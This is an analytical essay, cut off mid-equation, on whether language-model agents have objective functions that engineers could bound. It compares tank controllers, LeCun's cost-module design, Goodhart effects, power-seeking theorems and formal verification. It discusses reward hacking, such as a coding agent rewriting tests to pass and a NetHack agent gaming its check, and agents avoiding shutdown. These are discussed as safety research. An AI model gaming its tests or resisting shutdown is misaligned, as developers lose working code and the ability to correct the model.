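# Do language-model agents have an objective function that engineering analysis could bound?

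## What an objective function is, and where a language-model agent might have one

An objective function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and engineers build or train a system to raise or lower that number. For example, the designer of a water tank's controller might use the squared gap between the actual and desired water levels as the objective function, and the controller then adjusts a valve to keep that number small. This objective function is defined over world states, because it depends on a condition in the world, the water level. The designer can read the function, and she knows how fast the valve moves and how much water can flow in, so she can calculate, before switching the controller on, how high the water could rise.

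A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes text that triggers actions, and it receives the results as text. Developers train the model to predict text, then to give responses that people prefer, and increasingly to complete tasks. This training does not leave a function in the finished system that scores states of the world and that an engineer could read. Could anyone still do for such an agent what the designer did for the tank?

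The question matters because many warnings about AI start from an objective. *The HAL dilemma*, an essay from the American think tank Brookings, describes AI systems that optimise for objectives that looked reasonable to their programmers and produce behaviour that nobody intended. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can write down only an approximation of what they want, and that training delivers only an approximation of what they wrote. Under enough optimisation, they argue, capable systems end up pursuing the wrong goals and resisting correction.

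One reply is that such warnings do not apply to language-model agents. We can say what it would mean for the tank controller to act outside its objective because somebody wrote that objective down. A system with no function that scores states of the world has no such objective to act outside, so talk of strategic behaviour "outside the objective function" fits a different kind of machine. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who wants machines built around explicit objectives, distinguishes sharply between those machines and language models. The opposite reply agrees that the function is missing but finds this alarming, because an engineer who cannot say what the system optimises has trouble starting the analysis. *Out of Control* (2025) argues that formal control theory, the mathematics behind the tank calculation, is key to the assurances that governments and regulators will need about AI.

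### What a bound needs

A bound is a limit on the probability or size of harm that follows from stated assumptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a simple example that shows how much a bound depends on its assumptions. A policy is the rule by which a system picks its actions. In a language model, the policy is the trained network, which gives the probability of each next action or token (a word or piece of a word). Let $G_S(\pi)$ be the score of policy $\pi$ on the objective that the designers specified, and $G_H(\pi)$ its score on what they actually want. Suppose the two scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every available policy. Then a system that picks the policy with the highest $G_S$ falls short of the best possible $G_H$ by at most $2\varepsilon$, because the specified objective can overrate the chosen policy by at most $\varepsilon$ and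 underrate the best one by at most $\varepsilon$.

The proof takes one line, but its conditions are hard to meet. The gap has to stay below $\varepsilon$ on every policy the system could adopt, including untested ones. $G_H$ has to take the disasters into account. The system also has to actually maximise $G_S$, which we can't assume of a language-model agent, even where a candidate for $G_S$ exists.

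Strategic behaviour is action chosen for its later effects, including effects on other agents, on overseers or on the scoring of the task. A coding agent behaves strategically when it studies how the grader works before writing any code, as does a chess program when it gives up a knight to win a queen. This definition does not mention an objective function. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) bases its case for concern on abilities, and explicitly avoids relying on "utility function maximization". The systems it describes make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world that represent reasonably well what gaining and keeping power would bring about. So at least one developed version of the warning does not depend on anyone having written down an objective function, though it does depend on the systems planning in this way.

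### Why different goals favour the same means

Warnings about strategic behaviour lean on an argument in which the content of the goal hardly matters. Let $U$ be any rule that scores how things turn out, and let the value of a policy be the score it can expect, $V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi]$. Now give the system some extra options, say more computing time or a password, while everything it could do before stays available at no added cost. Write $\Pi_1$ for the old set of policies, $\Pi_2$ for the larger one and $\sup$ for the best attainable value. Then

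$$\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_2}V(\pi)\;\ge\;\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_1}V(\pi),$$

because every old policy is still there to be picked. The step uses no fact about $U$. An agent that repairs software and an agent that books flights can both do at least as well with more options, and both will usually fail if someone switches them off halfway. Researchers call this overlap instrumental convergence: many different final goals favour the same intermediate ones, among them acquiring resources and staying in operation.

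People sometimes infer too much from the inequality. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that its two sides can be equal, and then the extra options are worth nothing. Real resources take time to acquire, and acquiring them may provoke a response. An agent whose task is complete has no reason to keep running, and an objective can favour accepting an authorised shutdown. They add that the theorems of Turner and colleagues (2021), which researchers often cite on this point, describe optimal policies in idealised decision problems under particular symmetry assumptions. A trained network may be far from optimal.

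There is still reason to take the argument seriously. Carlsmith notes that contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it. The argument applies to any system whose behaviour some $U$ predicts, even if that $U$ does not exist as code. Anyone who dismisses the warning for language-model agents therefore has to show that no such $U$ fits them, and reading the training code will not settle that.

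### What each stage of training scores

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI whose whole development is public, including the data and intermediate versions. Its reasoning models went through the now usual sequence of text prediction, preference feedback and rewards for results that a program can check. For the 32-billion-parameter model, text prediction on general data took about 47 days, and the tuning that followed took about nine.

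During text prediction the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss (the quantity that training lowers) depends on the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_t\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights and $x_{<t}$ for the text so far. The loss is 0.69 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 when the probability is 0.9. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) reports that this objective stayed the same while models grew from 1.5 billion parameters to several hundred billion. Developers then usually continue with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of good answers and uses almost the same loss function. *From Training Exposure to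 Membership Evidence* (2026) re-ran the later training of the small open model OLMo 2 1B, using the same prediction loss at this stage but applying it only to the assistant's side of the conversation.

So the score concerns only text that already exists, not what anyone might do after reading it. The model may still learn a good deal about the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites Othello-GPT, a model trained on sequences of game moves, as evidence that internal representations of a world can emerge without being part of the training objective. Representing the board does not by itself give the model a preference for one position over another, though later training could use that representation.

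Preference feedback means training on judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers may first fit a reward model, a second network that predicts these judgements, and then tune the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation skips the second network and tunes the language model directly on the judged pairs. Theorists can calculate an implied reward from the tuned model, which is the reward function for which its policy would be optimal. In either case, developers usually keep the model close to an earlier version, the reference model, by penalising KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Srivastava and Aggarwal note that without this penalty, a model can drift into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward.

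*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes preference training as a decision problem that lasts one step. The model receives a prompt and emits a response $a$, the response receives a score $r(a)$, and the episode ends. A human judge who prefers one answer about medication to another may well be thinking about consequences, but she scores the text without observing what happens when someone takes the medicine.

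With outcome reward, the training score depends on the result of a task. Zhang and colleagues formalise this kind of training as many steps in an environment with a "full world state", only part of which the agent observes, and with a reward for completing the task, such as passing unit tests (small programs that check whether a piece of code does what it should). The simplest version of the objective appears in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026):

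$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,Y(\tau)\,].$$

A model $\pi_\theta$ attempts a task $x$ drawn from a collection $\mathcal{D}$. The full record of what it did is $\tau$, and $Y$ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average of $Y$. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), the program that determines success may check the whole record or only the final state of the environment. Training on task success differs considerably from imitation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), which covers agents that look things up, describes fine-tuning on examples as "fundamentally imitation-driven", whereas task rewards let an agent learn from the long-term consequences of each decision to search.

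This is now ordinary practice, at least for code. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model on large numbers of synthetic tasks that come with environments in which the code can run. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at Amazon in eight successive stages, seven of them with some form of reward. The team put preference feedback last to limit the model's exposure to it, because a judge's opinion of open-ended writing is easier to game than a test suite. Every stage changed the same weights. The model solved 67.8% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, right after its coding-agent stage, and 65.6% after the search and preference stages that followed. The drop is small and may be partly noise, but it fits the team's statement that their ordering does not protect earlier gains. It is also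 a reason not to look for the finished model's objective in any single stage.

The premise that language models have no explicit cost function over world states is therefore only partly right. It fits text prediction and preference feedback well, since both score text, but it fits outcome reward badly. In outcome-reward training, the developer writes a function that scores the state of a software environment, including which files exist and what happens when they run, and training pushes the model towards states that score highly. The environment is small, often a single isolated copy of a program, and the function scores only what its checks cover, but the environment's state is a world state in the same sense as the level in the tank. The function is still part of the training setup, however. Once training ends, the developer has a set of weights, and she cannot look up the function in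 them.

### From a model to an agent

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, says that a model that answers one question and stops does not "maintain persistent goals" or act directly on outside systems. It becomes an agent when developers put a program around it. *The Shadow Self* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the language model is the core that reasons and decides, and other components are attached to it. The surrounding program gives the model instructions and a list of tools. The model writes text, part of which is marked as a command. The program carries out the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that the work is finished or the program stops it.

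Zhang and colleagues divide an agent's possible actions into text, which leaves the environment unchanged, and structured actions, which fetch information or change something. The same network produces both in the same way, as tokens, but the loop around it can turn some of those tokens into actions such as deleting files. The agent's persistence also comes from the loop, because the instruction stays in the conversation and the model reads it again at each step. Much of what keeps the agent on its task is therefore plain text outside the network.

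### Four places to look for one agent's objective

Suppose a developer has a function that reads dates, three of its tests fail, and she tells a coding agent to make them pass. Suppose also that the agent was trained roughly the way Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained theirs in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. There are at least four places to look for this agent's objective.

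The training loss is the number that the optimiser lowered at each update. In the reward stages of *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, it was based on comparisons between attempts at the same task. In this family of methods, the model attempts a task several times, and the update raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that did better than the group's average and lowers it for the rest. A small penalty discourages drift from the reference model. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the comparison contributes nothing to the update, whether they all succeeded or all failed. So even during training the loss was not simply a count of successes, and nothing computes it while the agent works on the dates.

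The reward signal is the score that fed into the loss. For repository tasks, Mehta and colleagues ran hidden tests that failed before the repair and should pass after it. The reward was the fraction of these tests that passed, but it fell to zero if the agent broke any test that had worked before. Unlike the developer's request, the reward depended on keeping the rest of the program working, and it came from hidden tests rather than the three readable tests she pointed to. An agent that rewrote those three tests so that they always passed would satisfy her request literally, but would have earned nothing for it under hidden tests of date reading. It would have earned the full reward if its makers had run the visible tests as the agent left them.

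Her request is the assigned goal, the task stated in the agent's instructions. It is the easiest of the four to read, but it too doesn't fully capture what she wants, which is presumably a program that handles dates correctly.

The remaining possibility is the pursued goal, meaning the result that best explains and predicts what the agent does across situations, whether or not anyone assigned it. This might be working code, passing tests, or the approval of whatever does the grading. On an easy bug, all of these lead to the same repair, so watching the agent fix it doesn't show the developer which goal it is pursuing. Suppose instead that one of her three tests wrongly requires the function to accept 31 April. An agent pursuing working code would report the bad test, one pursuing passing tests would make the function accept 31 April, and one pursuing approval would do whatever it expected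 the grader to check. Even a well-chosen set of cases may be consistent with several goals, and Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, conclude that researchers also need to look inside the model.

Sienicki and Sienicki draw nearly the same distinctions. They separate the training criterion, the instruction at deployment and the objective that describes deployed behaviour, and they warn that training with a reward does not establish that the system maximises that reward in use. Maier and colleagues call the contrary belief the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and reject it. They divide a trained model's shortfall from the ideal into three parts:

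$$\text{shortfall}=\text{optimisation error}+\text{estimation error}+\text{approximation error}.$$

Training stops before it finds the best weights, the data are a finite and skewed sample of the situations that matter, and no network of limited size can represent every function. Each of these limits adds an error term that cannot be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three terms are zero. In practice, all three are positive.

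This argument is weaker than it looks when applied to goals, because a model that narrowly misses the ideal and one that has learned something else entirely both violate the assumption, and the sum does not show which has happened. The estimation error is the part to worry about. The paper's example is an image classifier that has learned to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them. It does well on natural photographs but may fail when the insect sits on an unusual background. The coding agent could similarly have learned to pass tests rather than repair code, in a setting where doing one nearly always meant doing the other.

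A gap between the four places is not necessarily harmful, and neither is surprising behaviour. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, including some successes. When the Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, professionals watching thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and Go players have since learned from it. In another case, researchers trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon of the computer game NetHack, and it reached an impressive success rate of 40%. It did this without leaving the first level. It hunted and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, in which monsters keep changing their appearance, then waited until one of them looked like the Oracle. The reward function counted this as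 success.

Both systems scored well by means that their makers had not foreseen. AlphaGo's move helped it win at Go, as its makers wanted, while the NetHack agent satisfied a check that stood in for what its makers wanted. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat an unexpected strategy as something to judge against the requirements of the task, including those missing from the score. The developer with the broken dates could get either kind of surprise. The agent might replace her function with a call to a well-tested standard library, which she would probably welcome. It might also write code that passes every test but has a security hole, which Dharna and colleagues list among the familiar failures of code-writing models, and neither her instruction nor her tests would reveal the problem.

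## What an explicit objective lets engineers bound, and what it leaves out

The developer with the broken dates can test her agent, but she can't rule out a bad repair in advance. The designer of the water tank can rule out an overflow. Suppose the tank overflows above a level of 100, the pump adds at most 5 in one time step, and a rule keeps the pump off whenever the level is above 95. Let $x_t$ be the level at step $t$, $u_t$ the amount the pump adds and $d_t$ the amount that drains away. Then

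$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t-d_t,\qquad 0\le u_t\le 5,\qquad d_t\ge 0,\qquad u_t=0\ \text{ if }\ x_t>95.$$

One step can raise the water to 100 at most if the level is 95 or lower. When the level is above 95, the pump is off, so the water can't rise. A tank that starts at or below 100 therefore never overflows.

To prove this, the designer had to know the current level, how it changes at each step, and that the rule about the pump always holds. If her knowledge is less exact, she can work out how the design must change. If the gauge can read 2 too low, the pump could run at a true level of 97 and raise the water to 102, so she would lower the cut-off from 95 to 93. If the pump reacts to a reading that is one step old, the cut-off must be 90. If rain can also fall into the tank, no cut-off is low enough, and she needs a drain or a roof.

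The limit of 100 follows from the pump's capacity and the cut-off, and the proof does not use the controller's objective. The designer can use the objective to predict where the water will usually settle, say near a target of 80. Even if a language model chose the pump's setting at every step, the tank would not overflow as long as the cut-off worked.

Most of the proof's assumptions don't hold for a language-model agent. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* separates problems in which the engineer knows the dynamics and sees the full state, which classical control handles, from problems in which she must estimate a hidden state or learn the dynamics from data. With an agent working on a company's software, she faces both difficulties. The agent sees the output of its commands, which reveals only part of the machine's state and very little about the people using the machine.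 Nobody has an equation for what a colleague will do after reading the agent's email. There is also no limit like "at most 5 a step" on how much the agent can change, since one short command can change a single character or erase a disk.

Written constraints are the one ingredient of this analysis that an agent can have. The program around the model can block certain commands as firmly as a cut-off stops a pump. An instruction in the conversation, such as a request not to delete files, only makes deletion less likely.

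### LeCun's objective-driven design

Yann LeCun would build a model of the dynamics and a readable cost into the machine itself. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, describes a system made of separate modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts the state that would follow from an imagined action. A cost module scores the predicted states, and an actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. If $f$ is the world model and $s_t$ the state it predicts for step $t$, the actor solves roughly this problem:

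$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}}\;C_{\text{task}}(s_H)+\sum_{t=1}^{H}C_{\text{guard}}(s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t).$$

The task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal. The guardrail costs, which LeCun describes as immutable, apply to every state along the way. He points out that this is model predictive control, a standard engineering method in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the start of the plan, measures again and replans.

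LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. At the highest level, the system's objective is to reduce the distance to Paris. The level below then has to reduce the distance to the airport, and lower levels have to get to the street and hail a taxi. Guardrails apply at each level. Because the system plans while it runs, an engineer could in principle read a plan's predicted objective value before the system acts on it.

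Whether the guardrails amount to a limit depends on details. In the 2024 design they are terms in a sum, and a planner that minimises a sum can accept more of one term to get less of another. Suppose an operator mistakenly asks for a water level of 104, the task cost is $(104-x)^2$, and the guardrail charges $\lambda$ for each unit above 100. For $\lambda$ below 8, the total is lowest at

$$x=104-\frac{\lambda}{2},$$

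so a charge of 2 leads to a level of 103 and an overflow. A charge of 8 or more holds the water at 100. The penalty works as a limit only if it outweighs anything the task could gain by crossing the line, and the engineer has to know how large that gain can be. She can avoid this calculation by making the planner discard every plan that crosses 100, but then she has to decide what the machine should do when no plan is left.

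The guardrails also apply to predicted states. If the world model predicts a pump flow of 4 when it is really 5, a plan to go from 96 to exactly 100 ends at 101. LeCun allows for uncertainty by having the system consider a set of plausible predictions, but he leaves open whether it plans for the average case or the worst. If a plan ends at 97 nine times in ten and at 101 otherwise, a planner that uses the average would accept it, because the average is 97.4, while one that considers the worst case would reject it.

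Imperfect search affects how well a planner does its task more than whether it stays within its guardrails. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls that the pioneers of AI hoped to solve any problem by searching for an answer they could check, then found that most interesting searches are intractable. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of cities. A planner will therefore often use a good plan rather than the best one. It can still check that plan against the guardrails, because checking one plan takes far less computation than finding the best.

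No general-purpose system of this kind exists yet, so the case for the design's safety has so far rested on its structure. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), LeCun's company AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion to build world models for uses such as industrial process control, robotics and health care, and he told an audience in June 2026 that human-level systems would not arrive next year.

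### LeCun and Bengio on machines without goals

The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* reproduces a post that LeCun wrote in answer to Yoshua Bengio after the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. By LeCun's account, Bengio had advised building AI systems that make predictions but have no goals, modelled on an idealised scientist, because goals would give a system drives and bias it in dangerous ways. LeCun replied that nothing useful can be done without an objective. Both think language models are unsafe, but LeCun holds that "they are unsafe precisely because they don't have any objectives" and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He recommends building machines that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails.

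Even if LeCun is right that language-model agents have no objective, they may still behave strategically. The people who wrote the training text had goals, and they planned, bargained and sometimes cheated. A model that imitates them well may do the same, and engineers would have no cost function to inspect for the cause. The lack of an objective would make such behaviour harder to bound but no less likely, so it is not a reason to dismiss warnings about it.

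LeCun's premise is also hard to reconcile with outcome reward. He describes this kind of training himself in LeCun and Manyika, saying that developers can run and check outputs such as programs and proofs, then adjust the model to favour the good ones. He adds that a "pure" language model does no search, while systems that generate many candidates and select the best do a very primitive kind of search.

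An older argument of his concerns accumulating errors. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then LeCun gives the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct as

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n.$$

With $e=0.001$ and $n=1000$ this is 37%, and he concluded that language models cannot be controlled without a major redesign. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later token can repair an earlier mistake. A coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and corrects the line violates the second assumption. The formula is therefore of little use for analyzing agents that can test their own work, though its warning is still fair for actions that nobody can undo.

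LeCun's most recent remarks are milder. In an earlier talk in Paris, which *AMI not AGI?* transcribes in part, he contrasted systems that are safe by design with language models, whose safety comes from fine-tuning. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, on the South Korean news site iNews24). He also said that current AI mostly replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software. In those two fields, a program can often check the result, so developers can most easily train on outcomes there.

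If "unsafe" means lacking a guarantee, one can consistently hold that language models are intrinsically unsafe and that fine-tuning makes them acceptable. Fine-tuning can make dangerous answers rarer without making them impossible. The dispute is then about how rare they must be, which the absence of an objective does not settle.

Earlier that month, LeCun had given Fortune an interview, published as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun traced recent cases of rogue agents to flaws in their sandboxes, the isolated environments where developers run them. This explanation resembles the tank proof, with the sandbox as the cut-off. An engineer who could make the sandbox sound would not need to know what the agent was trying to do. But the explanation does not cover why the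 agents went through the gaps, which would be useful to know when guessing where the next gap will matter.

The predictor Bengio proposes as an alternative becomes part of an agent once someone automates acting on its predictions. A program could query it for the action most likely to sell a product, carry out that action and query it again. Bengio suggests instead using the predictor as a guard that estimates the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. He has proposed a mathematical bound on the probability, but someone still has to decide what counts as harm and how much of it to risk. Predictions can also change what they predict, so a machine without goals can still affect the world. Maier and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions alter what its users do later, and therefore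 the data it learns from. They leave this effect out of their main argument because research on it is too preliminary.

### Whether anyone can write the cost

LeCun's design makes safety depend on the contents of the cost module, and Steven Byrnes, who researches this problem full time, argues that nobody knows what to write there. LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a fixed "intrinsic cost" with terms such as hunger, pain and curiosity, and others meant to make the machine care about people. In his response to the paper, Byrnes objects that the self-regarding terms would give the machine an incentive to stay in operation and gain control over resources. He thinks removing them would not solve the problem, because useful motives, such as wanting to design a better solar cell, create the same incentive, and the machine may need curiosity to learn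 at all.

The terms about people are harder still. LeCun's paper gives only a few phrases on how they would work, so Byrnes fills in a plausible version. People watch video from the machine's cameras and rate how happy and friendly the humans in it seem. Developers train a network to predict these ratings, then freeze it and install it as part of the cost. A machine that kept people drugged until they thanked it constantly could score very well. The planner would also search an enormous range of plans for those the network rates highest, and these are likely to include strange cases that the network rates wrongly. Another network, the critic, learns to predict future costs and can also make errors.

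Engineers could add a penalty for doing anything unfamiliar. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but he expects the obvious versions to stop the machine from learning new things or inventing anything, which would give up the capability that made the design attractive. Also, if the penalty is computed from the world model's internal representations and the world model keeps learning, the same numbers may come to stand for different things, so the penalty could change in effect even if its formula stayed fixed.

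This critique addresses a sketch, and Byrnes says that LeCun may have had something else in mind. He claims that the problem is unsolved, not that it is insoluble. The critique is also weaker for narrow machines. A cost function for a water tank or a chemical reactor can refer to levels and temperatures that sensors measure directly, and process control is among the applications AMI Labs has announced. Specifying the cost function gets harder as the machine's range of action widens, because it then has to cover people's interests in situations that the designers never considered.

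Byrnes grants the design one advantage over language models. Its world model and the part that evaluates outcomes are separate data structures, and engineers know where each one is and how it changes. This tells them where to look and intervene, even if both are networks with billions of unreadable numbers.

### When more optimisation starts to hurt

Goodhart's law holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The usual example in AI is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its reward was the game's own score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, but the agent learned to go round in circles hitting targets and never finished. Although the scoring rule was explicit, the researchers had not foreseen this behavior.

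Maier and colleagues use recent mathematics to argue that such failures are likely in general-purpose AI. Let $M$ be the score that training raises, $G$ the developer's true goal and $\xi=M-G$ the discrepancy. The value of $G$ among the candidates with the highest $M$ depends on the tails of the distributions of $G$ and $\xi$, which describe how often extreme values occur. If extreme values of $G$ are more common than extreme discrepancies, a very high score usually reflects real success, and optimisation stays useful. If extreme discrepancies are more common, the top scores come increasingly from candidates that exploit the discrepancy. In the worst regime, which they call strong Goodhart, further optimisation lowers $G$. They argue that because nobody can write $G$ down, nobody can know the tails or predict when further optimisation will start to lower $G$.

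A small example shows both why this is plausible and where it can fail. Suppose a developer has a language model write $n$ versions of a program and keeps the one with the best test score. Honest versions have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the tests measure it correctly. One version in a thousand, however, exploits a flaw in the tests, gets a perfect score and is worthless. The expected quality of the version she keeps is

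$$V(n)=0.999^{\,n}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The first factor is the probability that no version cheats, and the second is the average quality of the best of $n$ honest versions. Quality rises from 0.50 with one version to 0.90 with ten, peaks at about 0.94 with 31, and falls to 0.37 with a thousand. If only one version in a million cheated, the peak would come at about a thousand versions. The test scores only rise, so the developer can't use them to find the peak. She needs to know how often versions cheat. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, she would have to inspect about 3,000 versions and find no cheating.

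But she can recognise a worthless program even though $G$ can't be written as a formula. If she checked a sample of the selected versions as $n$ grew, she could notice the decline soon after it began and go back. Maier and colleagues are right that this doesn't tell her in advance where the decline will begin, but for most software the delay would be tolerable. Their argument is much stronger where people can't tell a good result from a bad one, or where the first bad result does irreversible damage.

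The underlying theorems are also narrower than the conclusion. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover particular families of distributions, and they call strong Goodhart only a "plausible default". They expect it because the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the score leaves out. This is a reasonable guess about tails that they say nobody can observe. Their milder regime is also less bad than it sounds. They say that optimisation becomes useless when the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the top scorers falls to zero. But if $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and follow normal distributions of equal width, each extra point of $M$ still brings an average gain of half a point in $G$, however high the score goes, even though that correlation falls towards zero.

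They propose limiting optimisation in a principled way, either by stopping training early to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent. But a margin has to be measured from some point, and by their own premise nobody can locate that point. Their argument supports caution about optimising hard for a score that people can't check, but it doesn't give developers a numerical limit.

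Explicit objectives are also no safer from Goodhart's law than trained ones. In LeCun's design, the planner searches for low-cost actions whenever the machine runs, so a better planner is more likely to exploit any mistake in the cost function. With a language model, much of the optimisation happens during training, and selecting among many candidate outputs can add more during use.

### When the objective could be any of many

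*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* applies when an engineer suspects that a system pursues something but has no idea what. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that moves between states and earns a reward for the states it reaches. They take any assignment of rewards to states and form every variant that rearranges the same rewards among the states. If one choice leaves open every kind of outcome that another does, and more, then under their conditions the choice with more options is optimal for at least half of the variants.

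The simplest example is an agent that can be switched off and has ten possible final states, each with a different reward. Being switched off leads to one of them, and staying on lets the agent reach any of the other nine. If every ordering of the rewards counts equally, the "off" state has the best reward in a tenth of the orderings. An agent that always goes for the best final state would avoid being switched off in the other 90%. This result comes from counting and doesn't assume that the agent fears being switched off.

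The theorem supplies a default expectation only for someone who knows nothing about the objective. Developers do not pick a reward at random from all the orderings, and if they train an agent specifically to accept shutdown, the count does not predict how it will behave. The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the agent could choose among nine distinguishable ways of being switched off, say with different parts of the work finished, the best reward would be as likely to fall on an "off" state as on an "on" state. Maier and colleagues, whose argument relies on instrumental convergence, note that some philosophers dispute that it is inevitable.

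An engineer who can read an agent's objective doesn't need the theorem, because she can calculate whether that agent gains anything by staying on. The tank's controller, for instance, has no action that affects its own power switch. For a language-model agent, the theorem justifies testing for resistance to shutdown, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular agent will resist.

### Guaranteed safe AI

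*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, proposes extending the engineer's kind of proof to advanced AI. The approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The tank example has all three parts on a small scale. Its world model is the equation for the level, its specification is that the level never exceeds 100, and its proof is the short argument about levels above and below 95. If the world model is probabilistic, the verifier would bound the probability of a violation instead of ruling it out.

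This approach does not require the AI to have a readable objective, because the specification is about effects. It could in principle cover a language-model agent, provided the verifier could analyse the network or check each proposed action before the agent took it.

A simple inequality shows how much the guarantee would depend on the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of a violation over $T$ steps is at most $\delta$ according to the model. Suppose also that at each step, whatever has happened so far, the model's probability for any event is off by at most $\varepsilon$. Then

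$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{violation})\;\le\;\delta+T\varepsilon.$$

If $\delta$ is one in a million, the model's error is one in ten thousand per step, and the task takes a thousand steps, the bound on the real probability is about 10%. Almost all of that comes from the model's error, and a better proof would not reduce that error.

Published objections concentrate on this weakness. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. He adds that the threats people worry about most involve systems too complex to model, such as human bodies and societies, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. These objections seem right about a proof that an AI will never harm anyone in any way. They are weaker against limited claims, such as that a program can't read memory outside its own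 allocation, because people designed computers to follow precise rules. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss the technical difficulties, and they offer several approaches to each component, from weaker to stronger. An intermediate version that covers a well-understood machine and a specific kind of harm could be worth having even if nobody ever builds the full version.

The specification presents the same difficulty as LeCun's cost. "The agent harms nobody" is much harder to write as a specification than "the level stays below 100." Still, a specification has the advantage over an objective that it only has to exclude unacceptable outcomes, not rank all the others. The tank's designer can forbid a level of 101 without deciding whether 70 is better than 80.

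### What a readable cost would add for the developer

Suppose the developer with the broken dates could replace her agent with one built to LeCun's plan. If the new agent made the function accept 31 April, she could check whether the cost rewarded passing tests over handling dates correctly, and whether the world model had wrongly predicted that the change was harmless. If both were sound, the planner must have missed a better plan. She could then correct the faulty part and rerun the case. With a language-model agent, she can rewrite the instruction or retrain the model, but she can't trace the mistake to a cost, because the network contains none that she can read.

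She could read the cost and still not know whether she had written down what she wanted. If it omitted security, a plan that left a security hole would still score very well. If she needs assurance that nothing outside the date function will change, it is more direct to run either kind of agent in a sound sandbox on a copy of the project and accept changes only to that function's file. The rest of her project is then safe while the agent works, for the same reason the tank doesn't overflow. But the rest of the program will call the new date function, and the restriction on files doesn't limit what the function does then.

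## What training theory says about the objective of a language model

Nobody can open a language model and read a cost in it, but an engineer can sometimes calculate one from how the model behaves. Preference training makes this possible because it usually aims at the solution of a known problem. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$, the developer wants the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

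Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ is the price, in units of reward, of each nat by which the policy departs from the reference model. Now define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

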